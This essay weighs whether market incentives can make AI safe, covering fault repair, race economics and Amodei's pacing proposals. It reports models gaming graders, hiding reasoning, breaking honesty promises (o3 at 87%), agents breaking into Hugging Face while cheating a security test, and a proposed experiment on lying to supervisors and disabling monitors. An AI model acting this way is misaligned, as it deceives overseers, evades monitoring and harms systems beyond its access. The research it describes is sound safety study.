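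The experiment can't show that repair usually works this way, because the penalty was a mistake. A company that corrects its graders, or penalizes only the final result, gives the model less reason to hide its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading. If those tests are reliable, a model that tries to game its grading doesn't always try to escape oversight.

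Developers can't fix a fault they have no way to measure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's earlier model Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for that ability didn't exist yet. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

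### Models that learn to please their grader

A model can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI study reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same way. They can behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

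The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different people and systems prefer. In one set, the grader prefers one thing and the users prefer the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

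Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. If each copy uses the marks it believes the grader likes, even though it believes users like the others, the model is following the grader. The researchers measure this with:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

Here R₁ is how often a feature, such as double quotation marks, appears when the grader likes it and users don't, and R₂ is how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. The logit of R is ln(R / (1 − R)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive Δ means the grader has more influence than the users.

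To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The researchers then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during the run, while the balance between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

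In another test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late copy but only by about 2 in the earlier one.

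The researchers also studied another model, gpt-oss-120b, in its ordinary form and in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, behavior shifted toward the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Learning to cheat had apparently made the model more inclined to follow graders' preferences in general.

The study supports half of the carry-over hypothesis. Cheating on tests and breaking promises appear to share a cause, the habit of doing whatever the grader rewards, but ordinary repair may not remove it. If a company penalizes a model for breaking promises, the model may learn only that this grader penalizes broken promises. Correcting the grader may not remove the habit either, because a reward-seeking model will then do what the developers want and receive no penalty. But a correct grader no longer gives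 reward-seeking models an advantage, so it may be better at preventing the habit than at removing it.

The study doesn't show that commercial models behave like this, because companies give them safety training. It also doesn't show what a reward-seeking model would do if it could escape its graders altogether. The researchers tested mainly programming tasks, and the fake documents may have had side effects. For the earlier copy, both sets of documents made broken promises less common. Newer models can also recognize the test. When GPT-5.5 recognized that a task set the grader against the users, it favored the users, which may mean that it cared about them or had worked out the answer the researchers wanted.

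Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more of this kind of training, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

Varied training could favor such a strategy. Suppose a company runs 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can succeed in at most 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it can succeed in at most 10. A strategy that works everywhere can succeed in all 10,000 in both cases.

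Varied training environments should therefore reduce cheating that depends on a flaw in one environment, which companies and customers would welcome. But they could also strengthen reward-seeking, because finding out what the grader rewards works in every environment. Doing what the user wants is a general strategy too, but it gets as much reward as reward-seeking only when the graders are right, and less when they are wrong. Visible cheating could fall while a more general fault grew, but this reasoning can't show that it is happening in the models on sale.

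### Why the lack of a catastrophe says little

Defenders of the carry-over hypothesis can point out that companies have repaired faults for years and no model has caused a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test did break into the AI company Hugging Face, but the damage was not permanent. The models may have done so little harm because they are well aligned, which would suggest that the repairs are working. But they may also be too weak to cause a catastrophe, in which case their record is little evidence that the dangerous faults are gone.

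For Anthropic's models, METR mainly gives the second answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. The claim about misalignment is based partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models.

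In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, but they attribute this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

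This removes some of the evidence for carry-over but adds little for the surface hypothesis. METR concluded only that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out hidden dangerous faults, not that the models had them. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.

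METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

To distinguish between the hypotheses, researchers would have to repair only the faults that a company can see, then measure the ones it can't. Existing studies supply most of the tools. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into ordinary computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when a model takes one. Researchers using this method don't have to trust the model's written reasoning or another model's judgment.

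The experiment could go like this:

1. Train several copies of one model in environments with many different flaws, until they cheat often.
2. Divide the types of flaw at random into a visible group and a hidden group. The repair team, which plays the part of the company, sees cheating only when it uses a flaw from the visible group.
3. Let the team repair some copies by penalizing the cheating it sees, and others by correcting the visible flaws and retraining. Leave a few copies unrepaired for comparison.
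4. Measure how often each copy cheats on new tasks with visible and hidden flaws.
5. Give each copy a chance to do something more serious in a sealed test environment, such as lying to a supervisor or switching off a simulated monitor.

The random division matters because companies usually fix the easiest faults first. If the hidden faults were also the difficult ones, nobody could tell whether they remained because the repair hadn't carried over to them or because they were harder to fix.

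Researchers could summarize the result as a carry-over ratio:

C = (percentage fall in hidden cheating) / (percentage fall in visible cheating)

Suppose both rates start at 40%, and the repair cuts visible cheating to 4%, a fall of 90%. Three possible outcomes are:

| Hidden cheating after the repair | Change | C | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | falls by 80% | 0.89 | Most of the repair carries over |
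| 40% | none | 0 | The repair affects only what the team sees |
| 50% | rises by 25% | −0.28 | The repair moves cheating out of sight |

The researchers would need a separate comparison of how often repaired and unrepaired copies lie and switch off the monitor. A repair might carry over from one kind of cheating to another but not to behavior that threatens human control, which is the only kind that matters for an unrecoverable catastrophe. The researchers could also test each copy's beliefs about its grader with the method of Højmark and colleagues. If a repaired copy stopped cheating but followed the grader as closely as before, it might behave well only as long as it expected someone to check.

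Comparing the two repair methods would test the view that bad environments are the whole problem. If that view is right, correcting the flaws in the environments should produce a high ratio even if penalties don't. If someone published the result, a company could choose the method that works.

A single experiment on today's models would not show whether the carry-over holds in a system able to take permanent control. That is the most important case, but nobody can test it safely, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment on increasingly capable models and look at the trend. If C stayed near 0.9, the carry-over hypothesis would look much stronger. If C fell from 0.9 in the weakest model to 0.5 in the strongest, a company's success in fixing its current products would be a poor reason to trust the next ones.

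## How much safety competing companies will pay for

Even if everything a company learned from fixing its products also made catastrophe less likely, the company would spend less on safety than society would want, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The remaining risk depends on how quickly spending reduces it.

### Private and social spending

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p₀ if nobody spends anything on safety, and each further dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. After spending s, the risk is p₀e^(−ks), where k measures how well the spending works. If a catastrophe would cost the company L, it wants to minimize:

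s + p₀e^(−ks) × L

The best amount to spend follows in three steps:

1. One more dollar reduces the company's expected loss by k × p₀e^(−ks) × L.
2. The company stops when this reduction is worth exactly one dollar. The risk that remains is then 1/(kL).
3. Solving for the spending gives s = ln(k × p₀ × L) / k.

If k × p₀ × L is less than 1, even the first dollar is a bad investment and the company spends nothing.

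Society faces the same problem with a much larger L. The table uses made-up figures. The risk starts at 50%, and k is 0.1 per billion dollars, so spending about $7 billion halves the risk.

| Loss the spender counts | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | nothing | 50% |
| $100 billion | $16 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $39 billion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | $62 billion | 0.1% |
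| $1,000 trillion | $108 billion | 0.001% |

A company with $1 trillion at stake spends about $39 billion and leaves a 1% risk. A society with $1,000 trillion at stake spends about $108 billion, less than three times as much, and leaves a 0.001% risk, which is a thousand times lower.

People who trust the market can take some comfort from this, because the company's self-interest alone cuts the risk from 50% to 1%. That is enough for someone who would accept a 1% risk. If better research made k ten times higher, the company would spend only $6 billion and leave a risk of 0.1%.

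Pessimists can reply that the company saves $69 billion and leaves society with an expected loss of $10 trillion. In this model the ratio between the two risks always equals the ratio between the two stakes, so better research lowers both risks without changing their ratio. Starting with safer technology doesn't reduce the remaining risk either, unless the technology is already safe enough for the company. If the risk started at 5% instead of 50%, the company would spend $16 billion instead of $39 billion and still leave a 1% risk.

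The difference in spending is small only if the hundredth billion dollars works as well as the first, which is a generous assumption. Suppose instead that the risk falls as p₀ / (1 + s/10), where s is spending in billions of dollars. Spending is just as effective at the start but becomes less so as it grows. The company would then spend $61 billion and leave a 7% risk, while society would spend $2.2 trillion and leave 0.2%. A modest subsidy would no longer make up the difference. And if the surface hypothesis is right, some of the risk doesn't respond to this kind of spending at all.

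The formula agrees with an older result from computer security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organization should spend at most about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. The company with $1 trillion at stake starts with an expected loss of $500 billion and spends about 8% of it, well within the limit. A company can therefore leave a serious risk in place even when it spends the amount that is best for itself.

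Economists who have estimated what society should pay get large numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same value of $100,000 a person for avoiding a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting the benefit to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure, at least 10% of consumption every year for a 1% risk. That figure is for removing the risk entirely, whereas Jones's depends on how much the spending reduces it.

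### Hidden safety, shared research and late harms

A company may not spend even the $39 billion. It stands to lose customers, among other things, but they will stop buying from it only over dangers they know about. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that companies have a reason to underinvest in safety when buyers can't learn how likely a product is to fail or how bad a failure would be. In the table, a company whose stake falls from $1 trillion to $100 billion because buyers can't tell how safe its product is spends $16 billion and leaves a 10% risk.

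Buyers of AI can't easily tell how safe a model is. According to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, often for commercial reasons. Even a company that published everything would struggle to prove its model was safe, because nobody can yet give reliable, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. Public tests like Gray Swan's let buyers compare how often models cheat, but they can't show which of two well-behaved models is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

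Safety research is also easy to copy once a company publishes it, which is good for safety but gives each company less reason to pay for it. Suppose three companies each have $1 trillion at stake, face the same risk and share all their research. Together they would do best to spend $50 billion, which would leave a risk of 0.3%. But a company that expects its two rivals to spend $26 billion between them will add only $13 billion, because that brings the risk down to 1%, the level at which it would have stopped on its own. The three companies therefore spend $39 billion in total, the same amount one would have spent alone.

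Keeping the research secret would give each company a reason to pay for its own, but a discovery would then protect only the systems of the company that made it. Trout thinks this problem is mild for many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, and competing companies pay for both. He believes companies neglect research on catastrophes that haven't happened yet, because it does little to improve their current products.

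A company gives less weight to harms that come later. If the company discounts future losses by 10% a year, a $1 trillion loss ten years from now counts as $386 billion today. It then spends $30 billion instead of $39 billion and leaves a risk of 2.6%. Managers who expect to have left by then may discount the loss more steeply.

Most of this is theory. The previous edition of Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of investment in AI safety were lacking. It relied instead on economic principles and evidence from other industries. The theory gives good reason to expect companies to spend too little on safety, but we can't tell from it whether they spend half of what they should or a hundredth.

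### Races with a prize for being first

The calculations so far assume that a company loses nothing by taking its time. But Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to a less careful competitor. A careful company also remains exposed to everyone else's mistakes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, quotes one who blames "privatized profits but socialized harms" for both rushing and underinvestment. The expert adds that recklessness by other developers threatens every developer's staff.

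*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

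A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the benefit and the cost are equal, which gives:

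safety level = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams produce a 50% risk of disaster and five teams an 80% risk. If e is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still produce a 60% risk. With no enmity, every team takes full precautions.

How much companies spend on safety therefore depends on how bad it is to lose the race. For a company that counts only profits, going bankrupt because a rival won is about as bad as human extinction, so e is close to 1. The people who run the company would survive its bankruptcy, so for them e should be much lower. If they make decisions as people instead of as shareholders, the race is far less dangerous.

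The model also assumes that the first AI is so powerful that second place is worth little, and that teams choose their precautions once and never revise them. Neither assumption fits the current market well. Several companies have earned billions of dollars while trading the lead, and each can see what the others release. The first assumption is more plausible if recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away.

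*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives earlier and is more likely to be catastrophic.

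Competition looked better in Tsoy's model of ordinary errors because a safer firm took customers from its rivals. In a race to AGI, safety doesn't help a firm win. The two models would conflict much less if customers could recognize the safer AGI and would wait for it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms neglect safety so badly that the expected value is negative, yet they keep racing. Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing," as quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work.

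A made-up example shows why this can be rational. Suppose two companies are racing, and whichever reaches AGI gains $1 trillion if the AGI is safe. There is a 40% chance that it causes a catastrophe instead, in which case each company loses the $2 trillion it is already worth.

- Reaching AGI is worth 0.6 × $1 trillion − 0.4 × $2 trillion, or −$0.2 trillion.
- Dropping out is worth −$0.8 trillion, because the rival still builds AGI and the risk remains.
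- Staying in the race with an even chance of winning is worth the average of the two, −$0.5 trillion.

Each company loses less by staying in the race, although both would be better off if neither built AGI. This may help explain why some executives warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. But outsiders can't confirm that the companies are in this position, because they don't know what risk the executives privately expect or how much the executives think winning is worth.

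In the economists' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but raises the risk if the number of firms exceeds the critical size. The argument that commercial revenue will pay for safety research is therefore stronger in an industry with few competitors.

A single firm might still slow the race by committing to more safety and less speed. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be credible, because every firm wants its rivals to believe it is going slowly. Even then, rivals may not slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), they speed up slightly if the prize is small compared with the rest of the companies' value.

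### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

One might expect a rival to become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that in a race it might not. The two rivals in his model are states, with the United States and China in mind, but the mathematics would be the same for companies. One of them, the leader, pays I to launch AGI first. The system is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each side loses D. The expected payoffs are:

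Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival chooses between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from launching only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a rival launches first even though it expects a loss.

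Suppose launching costs $100 billion, the system is 90% likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each side $20 trillion, and the follower gets nothing. Both rivals would want to be first to launch any system worth more than $111 billion. Yet the system would have to be worth $2.3 trillion to justify the leader's own risk. A revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), adds a planner who counts both sides' losses and, in this example, would wait until the system was worth $4.6 trillion.

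The result depends on winner-takes-all competition. If the two sides split the value equally, neither gains by going first and the suicide region disappears. A smaller share for the follower has much less effect. With the figures above, that share would have to reach about 49% to eliminate the region. Today's AI market has several winners, but that helps only if the companies expect several winners after AGI too.

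Concern about safety can make the race worse. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's only 90%. Launching first then reduces the company's expected loss from disaster by 5% of $20 trillion, or $1 trillion. That is ten times the cost of launching, so the company would launch even if the system earned nothing. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium, and sees the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If each company overestimates how careful it is, all of them have this reason to hurry.

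The cancellation also depends on which alternatives a company compares. Tan compares launching first with launching second, and assumes that the system is equally dangerous either way. But if a company holds back, its rival may hold back too, and further research may make the eventual launch safer. The expected loss then differs between the two choices, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan notes that a side that doesn't strike in a nuclear standoff can hope that nobody will, but his result holds only if AI companies have no similar hope that nobody will launch.

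### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. People often describe the AI race this way to explain why nobody can stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the benefits of winning may be smaller than the racers think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects more precisely that a large enough shared risk changes the structure of the game.

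Let W be the value of winning safely, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, and q its probability. A company whose rival has stopped can stop too and get 0, or build alone and expect (1 − q)W − qD. It prefers to stop when:

q > W / (W + D)

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this limit and a stag hunt above it. The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter will go after the stag if sure the other will. Above the limit, the race likewise has two stable outcomes, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, and both sides prefer the first.

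In the earlier example, W was $1 trillion and D was $2 trillion, so the limit is 33%, and the 40% risk is above it. The two companies that were racing at a loss would therefore both stop if each could be sure the other would too, and nobody would need to punish cheating. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit falls to 10%.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but it is less reassuring about small risks. For a 1% risk to justify restraint, a catastrophe would have to be more than 99 times as bad as winning is good. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so purely financial reasoning would almost never justify restraint at that level of risk. Its owners and executives could still favor restraint if they thought mainly about their own lives and families. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that an executive might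 also hope superintelligence would cure aging, which makes winning quickly more attractive.

The essay's simple version also assumes that both companies agree on the risk and that the winner's system alone determines what happens to everyone. If one company put the risk above the limit and the other put it below, they would face different incentives, and the less worried one would build regardless.

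Some leaders' statements do fit a stag hunt. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and he said, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer this, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

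### How much restraint self-interest can produce

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and decide when to stop developing. Stopping is permanent, but a firm keeps earning money from what it has already built. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the proportional increase in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster.

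This restrains firms without a regulator, but it may do so very late. If moving ahead would raise a firm's profit by 3% a month, the firm has reason to continue until the risk of disaster is also 3% a month. At that rate, the risk over a year would be 31%. The owners do stop eventually, because they share the loss, but they weigh higher profits only against the risk of losing all their profits, and ignore everyone else's losses.

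Restraint is also fragile. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, then in some equilibria neither firm ever stops. If they are too unsure that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect of information. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the risk of disaster in their model rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. The models give different results because they cover different kinds of information. Knowing how strong a rival is encourages a team to take risks, while seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. A company could in principle reveal that it had paused without revealing how good its best model was.

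Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. In the simplest version, the risk is constant at λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and there are three cases:

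| Risk of disaster | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| λ between the two limits | They may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − g)α | They can keep pace with safety, and racing forever is not an equilibrium |

Suppose progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 12%, and safety advances at half the top speed. The two limits on yearly risk are then 4% and 10%. At a yearly risk of 3% the firms race, and over ten years the risk adds up to 26%. Few people would call that sufficient safety progress, yet each firm is acting sensibly by its own standards. Self-interest can lead the firms to hold back when the yearly risk is very high, but it doesn't protect them from a risk that they accept each year and that becomes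 large over time.

The middle case matters most for the claim that market incentives are enough. Firms that wait for safety research only because each expects the other to wait haven't signed an agreement, so their restraint could count as a market outcome. But racing is just as stable in that case, and one company can't move the industry from racing to waiting just by slowing down. The model also treats safety progress as free, so it can show when firms would wait for safety research but not whether any of them would pay for it.

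Competition can make companies wait too long to launch. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can launch a new technology now or test it privately and launch later. A launch reveals whether the technology is safe. Launching early wins a larger share of the market, which can push firms to launch too early. But if the two technologies are similar, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's launch. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem changes from launching too early to waiting too long, and when the risk is high enough, neither firm launches early.

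This waiting works only because, in the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product with no further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for an unrecoverable catastrophe, which would destroy both firms.

Commercial secrecy also makes restraint harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. With a longer delay, a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, keeping pace is sustainable only if the delay is short. Leading developers already have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, and their customers have no particular reason to ask about them.

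## Whether safety research can keep up with capabilities

A company can have good reasons to pay for safety, work on the right problems and still finish too late. The market-sufficiency claim therefore requires safety research to make sufficient progress before somebody builds a system that could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, unless a survivable accident gives a useful warning between those two events.

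Nobody knows when AI safety will be sufficient or when dangerous systems will arrive. Suppose someone's best guess is 2034 for sufficient safety, with a standard deviation of four years, and 2031 for dangerous systems, with a standard deviation of three. If the errors in these guesses are independent and follow a bell curve, safety has a 27% chance of coming first. Delaying dangerous systems by two years would raise that to 42%. But the dates probably move together, because better AI brings both closer. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 11%, and a two-year delay raises it to 34%.

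The second date may be close. In a 2026 essay, Amodei pointed out that AI models, which could barely program four years earlier, now wrote most of the leading developers' code. He expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trend lasted another year or two. Amodei heads an AI company and has reasons to make AI sound powerful, but other forecasters also expect fast progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites forecasts of the time between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the top experts. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the forecasters also leave a 10% chance that it takes longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster.

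### Research that money can't hurry

Some research has to happen in order, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Suppose a safety program would take today's teams 10 years, including 3 years of experiments that must be done in order. Ten times as many researchers could cut the other 7 years to about 8 months, but the program would still take 3.7 years, and even unlimited money couldn't bring it below 3.

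Other research needs models that don't exist yet. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause some people wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a billion dollars for alignment research in 2023 would have bought much less than it does now. Money spent now may likewise buy little progress on faults that appear only in the next generation of models, because researchers can't study those faults until a company has built the models.

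Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a formula with this kind of limit. If a company gives safety research a share s of its computing power, and 5% is the normal share, the speed of learning is:

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning about safety happens regardless of how much computing power a company gives to safety research, for example when it studies the models it has already deployed. The other half depends on that computing power, with diminishing returns. Doubling safety research's share of the company's computing power from the normal 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only 21%. Doubling the speed of learning takes a 45% share, nine times the normal one. These numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real curve.

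### AI that does the research

People who expect safety research to catch up can reply that AI now does research. AI systems work faster than people and without breaks, so they could shorten even the steps that have to happen in order. Some plans depend on this. *The Checklist*, written by Anthropic's Sam Bowman in 2024, predicts that any adequate safeguards for extremely capable AI will probably come from "a surge of AI-accelerated safety R&D". Automated systems would then handle the remaining problems. A reader of *The Checklist* objected that the plan lacked a clear end point, which made it hard to tell whether the earlier steps would lead to an acceptable outcome.

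AI already helps with research on AI risk. Gan had Claude derive and check the algebra for the paper and write the simulation code, then checked all the output personally. That last step could become a bottleneck if AI produces research faster than people can check it.

AI labor also speeds up capability research. Suppose that without it, sufficient safety is 8 years away and dangerous systems are 5 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the times fall to 4 years and 2½ years, and safety still arrives later. To reverse the order, AI would have to speed up safety research more than 1.6 times as much as capability research.

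AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Engineers can quickly measure whether a change makes a model better at coding, so AI can try thousands of changes and keep the best. Measuring whether a change makes a model less likely to seize control is much harder. A model that has learned to please its grader might also produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong.

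Companies must also choose where to use AI labor. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. The estimate is rough, since Anthropic's staff labeled the work as best they could and some safety research needs little computing power. But it suggests that even a company known for safety uses most of its research computing power for other work. Commercial pressure would push companies to put more into alignment if poor alignment were holding back sales. But if a model is already aligned well enough to sell, another month of AI labor probably earns more when it is used to make the next model more capable.

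### Amodei's two essays on slowing down

In the September essay, Amodei says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. He thinks it is the main reason why AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. His second worry is that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face break-in with catastrophic results. He doesn't want to stop training models. But he thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

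1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether it keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone is complying.

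Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with evaluators. The other two steps are forms of coordination, so they are not part of the claim that market incentives are enough.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

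Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, which it calls an experiment. It has also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and also find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

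In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Anthropic's promised wait of 14 days per generation would then add up to 84 days. Under Amodei's law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months, which could provide about the extra year he wants.

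Both totals are probably too high, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait. If the new model would make research 50% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by only about 5 days. Six such waits set it back by 28 days, and the longer waits in the proposed law set it back by four to six months. The rule also lets Anthropic use a new model for safety research first, because it restricts only capabilities research.

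### What the essays imply about markets

Amodei says commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes AI more dangerous. His view is evidence against the claim that market incentives are enough to make AI safe, because he has inside knowledge of the industry and would gain from persuading governments that it needs no supervision.

Amodei's account isn't decisive evidence, partly because he also thinks competition can improve safety. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He seems to think that market forces can both help and hurt safety and that good companies can strengthen the helpful ones, but that the industry still needs a law.

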